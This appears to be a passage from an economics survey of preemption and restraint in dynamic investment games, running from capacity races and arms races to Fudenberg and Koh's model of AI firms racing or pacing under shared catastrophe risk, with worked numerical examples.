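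Firms might settle on an equilibrium that both prefer to the others. Novy-Marx notes that this is a reason to expect the 0.15 trigger within his share-based family, but he takes no position on equilibrium selection more broadly. By the same reasoning, firms choosing from the whole table would settle on the shared monopoly, even though it relies on perfect information.

Some Markov duopolies with sunk costs avoid this problem. In *Entry, Exit, and Technological Progress in Markov-Perfect Duopoly*, Abbring, Campbell and Yang (2026) prove that a game in which firms enter, improve their technology and leave for good has essentially one equilibrium under an intuitive refinement. Their result does not extend to firms that keep adding capacity in small amounts, where the trigger level is undetermined.

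### What the result takes for granted

Steg's two firms differ only in their stocks. They pay the same price for capacity, discount the future at the same rate and sell the same product. If one firm had cheaper capital, its zero-profit trigger would be lower than its rival's, so a formula with a single p* could not make both firms indifferent when ahead.

*A Dynamic Competitive Equilibrium Model of Irreversible Capacity Investment with Stochastic Demand and Heterogeneous Producers* (Kardaras, Pavlis and Zervos, 2025) lets producers differ in initial capacity, discount rates and costs. But each producer is too small to affect the price, so none has a reason to preempt another. The paper shows that a model with unequal producers can be solved, but not whether unequal rivals could deter each other.

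New capacity is also ready as soon as a firm pays for it. In the example, B starts to catch up when the price reaches 0.133. If B's plants took two years to build, A would keep its lead for longer, and B would have to start before the price reached that level. A is deterred by a loss of only 0.002, so even a small gain from the delay could make preemption worthwhile.

Finally, each firm must know both stocks exactly, since even a small error about the larger stock shifts the trigger. Two firms that know the level of demand can infer each other's stocks from the price, but with three firms, each could infer only the combined stock of the other two. A firm could then see that capacity had grown without knowing whether the largest firm had extended its lead or a smaller one had caught up, and under a rule like Steg's, the trigger would differ between these cases.

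## When reacting to a rival restrains the race and when it speeds it up

In some models, firms that react to each other's stocks build less than they would on fixed schedules, and in others they build more. The difference depends on how firm B responds when firm A adds a unit. A has an extra reason to build if B then builds less, and a reason to wait if B builds more.

### The sign of the reaction

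A new unit affects A's value directly, by bringing in revenue and lowering the price of A's other output, and may also affect it indirectly, by changing how much B builds. Chevalier-Roignant and Trigeorgis's condition for a Markov perfect equilibrium includes a term that multiplies B's investment by the negative effect on A's value of B owning one more unit. If B invests on a fixed schedule, A cannot influence B's investment, so this term does not affect A's choice.

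The running example shows how much the reaction matters. Let R be the number of units B adds for each unit A adds, so that R is negative if B cuts back. For two equal firms, Novy-Marx's condition for A to be just willing to build gives a trigger of

p*/(1 − (1 + R)/(2γ))

Novy-Marx uses γ for the reciprocal of the elasticity (2/3 here), so the original formulas look different. If B builds one unit less for every unit A builds, R is −1 and the trigger is 0.10, at which investment earns no profit. If B cuts back by half a unit, the trigger is 0.12. If B doesn't respond at all, it is 0.15, as under fixed schedules. If B matches A unit for unit, it is 0.30, the monopolist's trigger.

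On this scale Steg's reactive trigger never goes above the fixed-schedule level. With the highest permitted c, R is zero when each firm has 1 unit and −0.4 when each has 2.

Economists say a game has strategic complements if the players' best-response curves slope upwards, so that when one player does more, the other wants to do more too. If the curves slope downwards, the game has strategic substitutes. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare covers these terms and applies Fudenberg and Tirole's simple 1984 classification of games and investments to work out when a firm should invest to keep a rival out.

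The sign of the reaction determines whether it restrains the race or speeds it up, but only if the rival's stock is harmful, as it is in all the models below. If A benefited from B's stock, for example because B's research also helped A, A would want to encourage B, and each kind of reaction would have the opposite effect.

### Shutting a rival out of a market that never grows

In *Investment Strategy and Growth in a New Market* (1979), Spence studied firms that can expand only as fast as physical and financial limits allow. Entering early or being able to grow quickly lets a firm invest preemptively. According to Novy-Marx, firms' capital grows in models of this kind while demand stays the same. Capital also never wears out, so investment eventually stops for good.

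The leader races to build more capacity than it would if both firms chose at the same time, because its extra plants make the market less profitable for the follower. The follower has to hurry too, because each unit of capacity it already has limits how much the leader can build.

Novy-Marx simplifies the race by letting the leader buy all its capacity before the follower buys any. If demand in the running example stays at X = 0.36 forever, a unit pays for itself at a price of 0.06, the discount rate times its cost.

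| | A's stock | B's stock | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.090 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| A chooses first | 4.86 | 3.85 | 0.085 | 2.03 | 1.61 |

A gains 0.03 by going first, and B loses 0.39. A's gain is small because B builds only about 0.2 fewer units for each extra unit A builds. An extra unit from A lowers the price, which discourages B from building, but it also reduces B's market share, so B bears less of the loss when its own plants lower the price further.

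When buyers respond less to price, the effect on B's share can be larger. If the elasticity were 2/3 instead of 1.5 and the two firms were equal in size, B would build a third of a unit more for each unit that A added. A would then lose by building extra plants, and would do best to build as much as it would if both firms chose at once.

A head start need not last if firms cannot react to each other. In *Capital Accumulation Games of Infinite Duration*, Fershtman and Muller (1984) assume that each firm chooses its whole path of investment at the start, and they give conditions under which the firms' capital stocks end up at the same point wherever they started.

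### Stopping early

*Capital as a commitment* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1983) showed that the same kind of race can also end in restraint. According to *Entry Deterrence by Timing rather than Overinvestment* (Huberts, Dawid and colleagues, 2015), its main finding is that, besides the equilibria in which the leader builds more and the follower less, there are Markov perfect equilibria in which the incumbent deters the follower from investing and competition is weaker. In these equilibria, both firms stop early because each would start building again if the other did.

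In the static example, suppose both firms stop at 3 units. The price is 0.109 and each makes a profit of 2.45. Their rule is to stay at 3 units as long as both have exactly 3, and otherwise to build until each has 4. If A adds a plant, B resumes building and both end up with a profit of about 2.00. Even if A reached 4.86 units before B responded, it would make only 2.03. Both profits are below 2.45, so neither firm wants to restart the race.

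The threat is credible because a firm that expects its rival to expand to 4 units does best by doing the same. It also satisfies the Markov restriction, because A's extra plant is part of the current state.

The drawback is that the model does not determine where the firms stop. They could also stop at about 1.4 units each, where their combined profit would equal a monopolist's, or continue to 4. They will stop at 3 only if each expects the other to treat 3 as the end of the race.

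### Preempting the preemptor

Novy-Marx points out that the leader's advantage in Spence's kind of race depends on no further plants being needed. Even with constant demand, plants that wear out need replacing, and either firm can build the replacement.

When there is always another plant to build, the smaller firm is well placed to build it first, because it is willing to build at a lower price. It can work out the price at which preemption would become worthwhile for the larger firm, and build just before the price reaches that level. Novy-Marx calls this "preempting preemption". Sunk capital helps the follower here, though economists usually see it as an advantage for the leader, because the follower's new plants are just as permanent as the leader's.

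The smaller firm doesn't always need to build this early. In the running example, if it has less than about 38 per cent of total capacity, it can wait for its fixed-schedule trigger, because the larger firm has so much output to protect that it would not want to build at that price. Above that share, the smaller firm has to build before that trigger to stay ahead of its rival.

These strategies make up Novy-Marx's share-based family. The trigger for equal firms ranges from 0.10, when a unit from A displaces a whole unit from B, to 0.15, when it displaces nothing. At 0.15, equal firms invest exactly as they would on fixed schedules, although each can react to the other. Novy-Marx concludes that solving for fixed schedules can be a convenient way to predict what reacting firms will do, even though the schedules themselves are not credible.

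The family stops at 0.15 because B cannot commit to waiting for a higher price. To support a trigger of 0.20, B would have to answer an extra unit from A with half a unit of its own, and hold back at prices between 0.15 and 0.20 when it was the smaller firm. But B would profit from building at those prices, and A would not punish it. A rule that depends only on current stocks gives B no reason to keep waiting.

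In all of these equilibria, a leader that can buy capacity before the market opens gains nothing from buying more than the follower. This result relies on the follower being able to add a little capacity at any moment. Huberts and colleagues model a market with uncertain, typically growing demand, in which an incumbent and an entrant can each expand only once. The incumbent can delay the entrant but cannot keep it out for ever.

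Their formula for the entrant's timing shows how. Suppose the price is X(1 − Q), where Q is total capacity, with the unit cost, interest rate and behaviour of demand from the running example. If the incumbent has a capacity of 1/3, the entrant waits until X reaches 0.225 and builds 0.22 units. If the incumbent has 1/2, the entrant waits until X reaches 0.30 and builds 0.17. The reaction is negative, so the incumbent has a reason to hurry. In equilibrium it expands earlier than it would without the threat of entry, and by a smaller amount because demand is still low.

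When Huberts and colleagues fix the size of the expansion, the entrant, rather than the incumbent, builds first. The entrant has no revenue from existing sales to lose when the price falls, and the incumbent can no longer preempt it by building a small plant.

Racing and restraint can also occur in the same industry at different times. In *Lumpy Capacity Investment and Disinvestment Dynamics*, where firms add or remove capacity in large blocks, firms that race to preempt each other in the short run often coordinate on capacity in the long run.

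### Matching every unit

In Novy-Marx's shared monopoly, two equal firms wait to build until the price reaches 0.30, and if one builds early, the other matches it. This applies the logic of early stopping to a market that keeps growing.

Suppose demand is X = 1.2 and each firm has 4 units, so the price is 0.30. If A adds a fifth unit and B doesn't respond, A's yearly revenue rises by 0.19, well above the 0.10 that a unit must add to cover its cost. If B also adds a fifth unit, A's revenue rises by only 0.09. A then bears half of the price fall caused by two new units, which is the same as a monopolist's loss from one, so A has the same reason to wait as a monopolist.

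B's threat to match is credible because A's move would leave B the smaller firm, and a firm that is slightly behind profits from catching up at any price above 0.15. The matching would stop once each firm had 11.3 units, when the price would have fallen to 0.15. If A built more than that, B would respond as if A's stock were fixed.

Demand must also grow fast enough relative to the discount rate. Otherwise a firm already ahead would rather defend its lead than let its rival catch up and have to wait for monopoly profits in the distant future. The running example easily meets this condition. Information is the weak point, because instant matching fails if the firms make even small errors in observing each other's stocks.

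### When firms can change capacity at a cost

In the running example, firms can build as fast as they like but can never reverse an investment. In another group of models, firms can expand or shrink, at a cost that rises with the speed of the change. In these models, reacting to the rival's stock makes both firms build more.

Reynolds (1987), in *Capacity Investment, Preemption and Commitment in an Infinite Horizon Model*, found that each firm in a duopoly invests less when its rival has more capacity. Each firm therefore has a reason to expand, because doing so reduces its rival's later investment. As a result, the firms eventually settle at a higher capacity than they would under fixed schedules, where this incentive does not exist.

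In a simple version, the price is 12 minus total capacity, and changing capacity at a rate of I units a year costs a firm I²/2 a year. The discount rate is 6 per cent and capital doesn't wear out. If the firms follow fixed schedules, each settles at 4 units and earns 16 a year. If they instead use Markov rules that are linear in the two stocks, each extra unit A holds makes B invest about 0.39 units a year less. Each firm then settles at 4.44 units and earns 13.9 a year.

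Both firms try to be the leader, so neither gets a leader's profit. According to Novy-Marx, Marco Hanig showed in a 1987 thesis that one firm can become the leader if its adjustment costs are high and its rival's are low. The firm with higher adjustment costs is more strongly committed because it finds it harder to change course.

If adjustment is very costly for both firms, the extra capacity shrinks. When adjustment costs in the example are a thousand times higher, each firm settles at 4.16 units. Novy-Marx interprets this as further evidence that strong commitment protects against preemption, because capital that is hard to remove deters the other firm. A simpler explanation in the example is that B reacts so slowly that A, which discounts future profits, gains little from the reaction.

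The time it takes to build capacity also matters. In Genc and Zaccour's model, new capacity becomes available after one period, and they contrast their results with those of Reynolds, in whose model it is available immediately. When Genc and Zaccour's firms have equal capacity and can remember the whole past, they invest less and earn more than they would on fixed schedules, because when one firm cuts its investment, the other does too.

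*A differential game analysis of R&D in oligopoly with differentiated goods* (2019) finds that firms that respond to the current state spend more on research than firms on fixed schedules if their prices or outputs are strategic substitutes, and less if they are strategic complements. Earlier work by Roberto Cellini and Luca Lambertini had found that the two kinds of strategy led to the same spending. Later critics argued that this was a mistake, and the 2019 paper reaches the same conclusion.

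### Why visible weapons can mean fewer weapons

In arms races the reaction can have the opposite sign from the one in Reynolds's model. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw (1987), in *Perfect equilibrium in a model of competitive arms accumulation*, model two countries that choose between weapons and consumption. Each country's security depends on the difference between the two weapon stocks, so if both add the same number of weapons, neither is any safer. If the countries cooperated, they would stop buying weapons and let the existing ones wear out.

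In van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's model, countries that do not cooperate hold smaller weapons stocks when they can see each other's stocks. The model uses Markov rules for countries that can see the rival's weapons and fixed schedules for those that cannot.

Suppose each country wants a lead of 10 weapons and each year loses 0.005 times the square of the gap between its actual lead and 10. Buying g weapons a year costs it g²/2. Weapons wear out at 5 per cent a year and the discount rate is 6 per cent. If both countries follow fixed buying schedules, each ends up with about 18 weapons. If each can see the other's stock and react to it, each ends up with about 14. Neither country gains a lead in either case because their stocks are equal.

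When West considers buying one more weapon, it knows that East will feel less secure and buy more. In the example, East's purchases rise by about 0.04 weapons a year for each extra weapon West has. The expected response reduces what West gains from the purchase, so West buys less. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson had described arms races with equations in which each side arms faster when the other has more weapons. In this model, expecting that response slows the race. The published version, van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw (1990), reports that welfare is also higher.

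Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw conclude that countries should be encouraged to observe each other's weapons. That advice depends on why each country wants weapons. If each extra weapon in a country's lead were worth the same to that country, East would have no more reason to buy when it was behind than when it was ahead. East would then not react to West's purchases, and monitoring would make no difference.

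Monitoring could even speed up the race if the country that was behind gave up. This can't happen in the model, because a country that falls further behind always wants more weapons. But a follower may give up in a race for a single prize. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, it drops out if the leader can be sure of staying ahead until the end, even if its own chance of winning would have been almost as good as the leader's. It competes only if it has some hope of becoming the favourite. An early burst of spending can end the race when the lead is safe, and a rival that can see the lead will give up sooner, but the same spending may only provoke a follower that can leap ahead.

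| Model | B's response when A adds to its stock | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Spence, fixed demand | Builds less | Leader builds more, and the total stock is larger |
| *Capital as a commitment*, early stopping | Starts building again | Both stop early |
| Novy-Marx, trigger 0.10 | Builds one unit less | More capacity than on fixed schedules, at no profit |
| Novy-Marx, trigger 0.15 | No change between equal firms | Same capacity as on fixed schedules |
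| Novy-Marx, shared monopoly | Matches A's addition | Less capacity than on fixed schedules |
| Reynolds, adjustment costs | Invests less | More capacity than on fixed schedules |
| Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw, arms | Buys more weapons | Fewer weapons than on fixed schedules |

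## Racing and pacing when a disaster would hit both firms

In the models so far, the worst outcome of a race is wasted money. Fudenberg and Koh wrote *Cooperating against Catastrophe* after several heads of AI companies had called for slower development. Their model adds a disaster that can permanently end both firms' profits if the more capable firm gets too far ahead of what is safe.

### Capability, safety and profit

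At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed of development from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. Like the stock of plants in the earlier models, capability never falls, but a paused firm can start again at any time. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of AI safety research, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

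There is no risk while the leading capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster strikes at a rate per unit of time, called the hazard, that stays the same or rises as the leading capability moves further above the threshold. The follower's capability does not affect the risk. A pause does not end the danger at once, because technology already above the threshold stays dangerous until safety catches up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, likewise object to models in which standing still is perfectly safe, since some risky technology may already exist. In Fudenberg and Koh's other model, *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, only further development is dangerous, and a firm that stops cannot restart.

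Until a disaster, a firm's profit at any moment is

e^(a × own capability − b × rival's capability)

with a greater than b, so both firms earn more if both advance equally. The example in this section uses a = 2, b = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate r of 3. One more unit of capability multiplies a firm's own profit by 7.4 and its rival's by 0.37. If both firms gain a unit, both profits grow 2.7 times.

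If r = 3 corresponds to the 6 per cent a year in the capacity example, one unit of time would be 50 years, and a hazard of 1 would mean a 2 per cent risk of disaster a year.

### What leaders and followers do

Fudenberg and Koh study two pairs of rules, which they call profiles. In the racing profile, both firms develop at full speed in every state. In the pacing profile, what a firm does depends on whether it is ahead, behind or level:

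| Position | Speed under the pacing profile |
|---|---|
| Behind | Race until level |
| Level, below the safety threshold | Race |
| Level, on the threshold | Advance at speed g |
| Level, a little above it | Pause until safety catches up |
| Level, far above it | Race |
| Ahead | Whatever is best against a racing follower |

The leader's best choice is to race until its capability is some distance above safety, then wait for its rival, safety or both to catch up. That distance can be zero, so that it waits immediately, or infinite, so that it never waits. The leader has more reason to wait when its lead is small, because the follower will soon close the gap and both firms can then pace together. The follower therefore has another reason to hurry, since narrowing the gap makes the leader more likely to wait.

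If two firms are level at the threshold and A speeds up, B falls behind and immediately starts racing. Since neither can exceed a speed of 1, A never gets ahead and can only take both firms into danger. B's response is credible because catching up raises B's profit and, as long as B is not in front, adds nothing to the risk.

Level firms far above the threshold race even though the danger is greatest there, because a pause would mean a long wait under high risk with no growth in profit. If the hazard is 0.9 everywhere above the threshold, level firms pause only when they are less than about 0.06 above it. If the hazard instead starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, at a rate that makes racing from the threshold equally costly, they pause at distances up to about 0.65 and race beyond that.

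### The effective hazard and its two cutoffs

A hazard that changes along the way is hard to compare with a single cutoff, so Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the actual risk. If R is the value of racing together for each unit of current profit,

effective hazard = 1/R − (r − a + b)

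In the example, profits grow at a rate of 1 when both firms race and 0.5 when both pace. Pacing on the threshold carries no risk and is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4. Racing is worth 1/(2 + effective hazard), which is 0.3448 at an effective hazard of 0.9.

Theorem 1 of the paper compares the effective hazard with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, which are 0.5 and 1.0 here.

| Effective hazard | Is racing a Markov perfect equilibrium? | Is pacing? |
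|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| From 0.5 to 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1.0 | No | Yes |

The cutoffs are easiest to understand with a constant hazard. A firm that stays on the threshold a little longer before racing gives up some capability but spends less time at risk. For each unit of capability it gives up, the firm spends 1/(1 − g) = 2 fewer units of time at risk, which reduces its total exposure by 1.8 at a hazard of 0.9. If only this firm holds back, its profit falls by a factor of e² per unit, a loss of 2 on the same logarithmic scale, which is more than the 1.8 it gains. If its rival holds back too, the loss is only a − b = 1, so both gain. A firm gains by holding back alone once the hazard passes the upper cutoff, and both gain by holding back together once it passes the lower one.

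Below the lower cutoff, no Markov perfect equilibrium can keep two firms that are level pacing on the threshold forever. If either raced instead, its rival could not overtake it, so it would face the same risk and earn at least as much as if both raced. At a hazard of 0.3, for example, racing guarantees a firm 0.435, while pacing gives it 0.4.

Above the upper cutoff, always racing is not an equilibrium because a leader on the threshold would do better to pace for a while, even against a rival that never slows down. The theorem does not rule out every other equilibrium there, and under the pacing profile firms still race from states far above the threshold.

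The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − g)b, so it is wide when each firm's progress greatly reduces the other's profit. If b were almost as large as a, pacing would be an equilibrium at nearly any risk, but racing would still be an equilibrium up to the same upper cutoff. The cutoffs rise with a. If racing raised a firm's own profit at a rate of 40 per cent a year and safety advanced at half speed, racing would still be an equilibrium at an effective hazard of 20 per cent a year.

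### A leader that slows down alone

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader has a capability of 0.2, which is on the safety threshold, and the follower has 0.1. If the leader slows to speed 0.5 while the follower races, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. The table gives each firm's value per unit of its own initial profit. The leader's first two figures are from the paper, and the others follow from its formulas.

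| What happens | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both race from the start | 0.3448 | 0.3448 |
| Leader slows until the follower draws level, then both race | 0.3396 | 0.4283 |
| Leader slows until the follower draws level, then both pace | 0.3699 | 0.4691 |

During the slowdown, the leader's own progress raises its profit exactly as fast as the follower's progress lowers it, so its profit stays flat. That period is worth 0.1504 to the leader. Discounting reduces the value of everything afterwards to 55 per cent. If both firms then race, the rest adds 0.1892 after discounting, for a total of 0.3396. The leader is safer for a short time but loses its lead, and it would have done slightly better to race instead of slowing down.

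If both firms pace after drawing level, the rest adds 0.2195 and the leader gains by slowing down. The leader gives up the same amount in both cases, so whether it should slow down depends only on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. Both firms prefer the third row to the first, but the leader can't bring about that outcome alone.

The example also shows that firms may race even when the danger is great. The paper's hazard rises in proportion to the distance above safety. If both firms raced from the threshold, the chance of disaster within one unit of time would be about 80 per cent. Each firm would still race if it expected the other to, partly because both discount so heavily that profits after that time hardly matter to them.

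### Faster safety, higher risk and more patience

Proposition 1 shows that faster safety progress, higher risk and greater patience can each widen the range of conditions in which pacing is an equilibrium and narrow the range in which racing is one.

Higher risk raises the effective hazard and leaves the cutoffs unchanged. Faster safety progress makes racing less dangerous, because the firms move past the threshold more slowly, but it also reduces what they gain by racing instead of pacing. The second effect is larger because, in the model, the hazard does not rise ever more steeply with distance. In the paper's example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the effective hazard from 0.90 to about 0.62. The upper cutoff falls further, from 1.0 to 0.6, so racing is no longer an equilibrium.

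Safety research cannot always rule out racing. When the hazard is proportional to the distance, racing remains a possible outcome in the example for any g below 1 if each unit of distance adds less than 4 to the hazard. (In the paper's version, each unit adds about 6.4.) At such low risk, two outcomes are possible even when safety progresses almost as fast as racing, and the firms reach the better one only if they expect it.

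Patience matters because a race gets more dangerous as it goes on, and a patient firm gives more weight to the later stages. If the discount rate in the paper's example were 2 instead of 3, the effective hazard would be about 1.12, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium. If the hazard were constant, patience would not affect either cutoff.

### What history-dependent threats add

The pacing profile depends only on the two capabilities and the safety threshold. Fudenberg and Koh also allow history-dependent strategies, including the threat to race forever after any deviation. They prove in Proposition 3 that this threat can sustain permanent pacing from a tie on the threshold exactly when each firm prefers pacing together to racing together. The hazard must never exceed (1 − g)a, so that racing forever is a credible punishment. A constant hazard of 0.9 meets this condition, but one that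 keeps rising with distance does not.

In the example, the firms start to prefer pacing at an effective hazard of 0.5, the same lower cutoff as before, so remembering past deviations does not extend the range in which they can pace permanently. It also makes mistakes far more harmful. If level firms in the pacing profile accidentally take a small step above the threshold, they wait for safety to catch up and then resume pacing. Under the punishment rule, the same step makes them race forever, and with a constant hazard, disaster is then eventually certain.

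History-dependent threats can support outcomes that are more profitable than pacing. In Proposition 2, the firms take turns, one racing while the other waits, and any departure from the schedule sets off permanent racing. Each firm waits through its rival's turn because its own turn will be worth a lot. This requires patient firms; in the example, the discount rate would have to be below 1.5. The arrangement is also less safe than pacing, since the first firm's opening turn already takes it above the threshold, so better cooperation between the firms can mean more risk for everyone else.

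Theorem 2 covers every subgame perfect equilibrium, including those that rely on elaborate threats. Under its first part, two firms that start level on the threshold always race if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and they discount the future enough. Each firm can guarantee itself the racing payoff, and under these conditions no other path earns the two firms as much in total. For this result to apply in the example, the discount rate and the effective hazard would have to add up to more than 5. At r = 3, permanent pacing could not work at low risk, but the theorem does not settle whether some other arrangement could.

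The second part puts a ceiling on the probability of disaster by any given date, provided that r is greater than a and g is greater than one half. The argument starts from the payoff a firm can secure by racing. If one firm pauses, its rival will want to protect its own profits from disaster, which also protects the firm that paused. Working backwards through a series of such pauses gives each firm a higher guaranteed payoff, which a path with too much risk could not deliver. The ceiling can be lower than the risk from racing only above the upper cutoff, because permanent racing is an equilibrium below it, including in the middle range, where the firms' expectations matter most.

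### Shared danger and the rival's reaction

In Steg's capacity model, a firm holds back only because of how its rival will respond to a larger stock. In the disaster model, the risk of disaster is also a reason to hold back. To separate the two, suppose B always paces, whatever A does. With a constant hazard of 0.9, A's profit would grow at a rate of 1.5 if it raced, and racing would be worth 1/(3 − 1.5 + 0.9) = 0.417. That is more than the 0.4 A gets from pacing, so A would race.

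With a constant hazard, danger alone is enough to stop A only from 1.0 upwards. Between 0.5 and 1.0, pacing also requires B to respond when A speeds up. This is a range in which rules that react to current capabilities can prevent a race and fixed schedules cannot. (If the hazard rises with distance, danger alone is enough from a somewhat lower effective hazard.)

As in Novy-Marx's shared monopoly, a firm that moves first gains no lasting lead, because its rival reacts. But a firm in the disaster model does not race to discourage its rival, since another unit of capability multiplies the rival's profit by 7.4 however far behind the rival is. Racing here is therefore not preemption in the strict sense used for capacity. It is more like the arms race, because each side wants to be ahead and neither gives up when it is behind.

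In at least one model, the prospect of a shared disaster does not restrain rivals. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analyses a winner-takes-all race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. Deployment costs I and succeeds with probability π. If it succeeds, the first to deploy gets a prize V, and if it fails, both sides suffer the same catastrophe. When the loser gets nothing, a player is indifferent between deploying and letting its rival deploy at V = I/π. The expected loss from the catastrophe cancels out of this threshold because it is the same whichever player deploys.

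If deployment costs 1 and succeeds four times in five, each player will deploy as soon as the prize is worth 1.25. If each player would lose 10 in a catastrophe, the prize would have to be worth 3.75 for a player to break even on average. If each would lose 100, it would have to be worth 26.25. The trigger for deploying is still 1.25 in both cases. Tan calls the range between the trigger and the break-even prize the "suicide region".

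The cancellation depends on what a player expects to happen if it waits. In Tan's comparison, the rival deploys instead, at the same moment and with the same chance of failure, so waiting cannot make anyone safer. The same logic applies in Fudenberg and Koh's model to a follower, who cannot affect the risk by slowing down behind a racing leader. It does not apply to the leader, whose own capability determines the risk, or to two equally capable firms that would each hold back as long as the other did. Tan's result fits a race in which a rival is certain to deploy, but it assumes away mutual restraint.

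An earlier model, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), comes closer to the middle range. Two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived risk exceeds the advantage of being first, but both countries may still accelerate.

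### What the model leaves out

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms have the same discount rate and, for most of the results, the same profit function. Proposition 3 allows the profit functions to differ, in which case permanent pacing is possible only if each firm prefers it to racing under its own profit function.

Fudenberg and Koh's model also has only two firms. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed and makes a disaster more likely once someone reaches AGI. In their model, firms choose how much to spend on safety, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's, safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. Letting firms choose their safety spending may change how rivals respond. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor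 speed over safety*, a company that could credibly commit to a slower and safer approach would lead its competitors to slow down too. A follower in the pacing profile instead keeps racing until it has caught up.

If development speeds up safety research, a pause also has a downside that Fudenberg and Koh leave out. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that technological progress can lower risk by bringing safety solutions sooner, and that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero.

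Development has no direct cost in the model, so a firm that pauses saves no money. Adding such a cost would presumably make slowing down more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the harm from a disaster, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about losses to society.

The assumption that both firms know the hazard and the exact position of the safety threshold is more doubtful. In the example, a firm that estimated the effective hazard at 0.4 would rather race than pace together, while one that estimated it at 0.8 would prefer to pace. Two firms with the same interests could therefore fail to agree on restraint because they disagree about the danger. The pacing profile also requires each firm to stay exactly at the threshold and to notice at once when its rival crosses it, but nobody knows how to measure that threshold for AI.

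## Seeing a rival's moves late

Under the pacing profile, a firm that speeds up gains nothing on its rival, because the rival starts racing at the same moment. If the rival finds out only later, the firm that sped up has a head start. Similarly, a firm that holds back in the hope that its rival will do the same has to hold back alone until the rival notices.

Fudenberg and Koh study late news of a rival's acceleration in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and late news of a rival's restraint in *Racing to Ruin*. Faster news never makes restraint harder to sustain in the first model, but it can in the second if each firm doubts that the other would ever stop.

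### Secret acceleration

Fudenberg and Koh study secrecy with a version of the disaster model in which a firm deploys each new model L units of time after developing it, and the model stays hidden until then. Both firms start out pacing, so each new model will be exactly on the safety threshold on the day of its release.

Suppose L is 0.2 and firm A secretly starts racing at time 0. Its first faster model comes out at time 0.2. Firm B sees it and starts racing too, but B's faster models don't start coming out until time 0.4. By then A's deployed capability is 0.1 ahead. Neither firm can exceed a speed of 1, so B can't close the gap while A keeps racing. In general, A gains a lasting lead of L(1 − g), where g is the speed at which safety advances.

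Whether the lead is worth having depends on the risk. Take the last section's numbers (a = 2, b = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5) and a constant hazard λ above the safety threshold. While A races and B paces, A's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2 and B's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.5. Discounting takes off another 3, so the present value of A's profits shrinks at a rate of 1.5 + λ once the risk of disaster is included. After B's response takes effect, the rate is 2 + λ. Adding up the two periods, A's value from racing is

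V(L) = 1/(1.5 + λ) − e^(−(1.5 + λ)L) × [1/(1.5 + λ) − 1/(2 + λ)]

Pacing is worth 0.4, as before. Setting V(L) equal to 0.4 gives the longest lag at which pacing survives:

L* = −ln[0.8(1 − λ)(2 + λ)]/(1.5 + λ)

| Hazard λ | Longest lag L* | Lasting lead at that lag | Extra profit from the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 19% |
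| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 36% |
| 1.0 or more | No limit | – | – |

The last column compares A's profit with what it would earn if both firms had raced from the start. At a hazard of 0.6, the firms are so close to preferring a race that a 4 per cent advantage tempts them. At 0.9, the advantage must be 36 per cent. The limit rises steeply near the upper cutoff and is already about 1.5 at 0.99.

Proposition 4 of the paper covers the general case. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff (0.5 here), firms can't sustain pacing at any lag, however short. If it is at or above the upper cutoff (1.0 here), they can sustain pacing at every lag. Between the cutoffs, they can sustain it at lags up to L*, provided that the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff however far the firms go. Joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag and every level of risk, so a short lag makes pacing possible but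 doesn't guarantee it.

Proposition 4 does not apply to the last section's main example, because the hazard there kept rising with distance from the threshold, which violates the proposition's condition on the hazard. The proof still shows that pacing fails for any hazard whenever secret racing is worth more than pacing. But if the hazard eventually passes the upper cutoff, racing may no longer be B's best response after B has caught A, so the threat that supports pacing may not be credible.

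### From reacting at once to never reacting

At a hazard of 0.9, racing is worth 0.345 to A if B reacts immediately, 0.372 if B reacts after a lag of 0.2, and 0.410 if the lag is 1. As the lag grows, the value approaches the 0.417 that A would get against a rival that kept pacing whatever happened. With a long enough lag, a rule that reacts to the rival therefore works almost like a fixed schedule. A delayed reaction deters A only if it comes soon enough to take back most of what A gained before it.

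This also explains why the lag stops mattering at a hazard of 1.0. Above that level, Fudenberg and Koh support pacing with the simplest possible strategy, a fixed schedule in which each firm advances at speed g after every history. The hazard alone keeps each firm on schedule, so neither needs to see the other's moves.

In the middle range, the strategy depends on history. Each firm paces as long as it has always paced and everything it has seen of its rival is consistent with pacing. Otherwise it races. The firms cannot use a rule based only on current capabilities, because neither can see the other's current capability. The threat to race is still credible because, as in the last section, a firm that holds back alone in this range gives up more profit than it saves in risk. Once B has seen that A raced, B therefore does best to race too, whatever it believes about the models A has not yet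 released.

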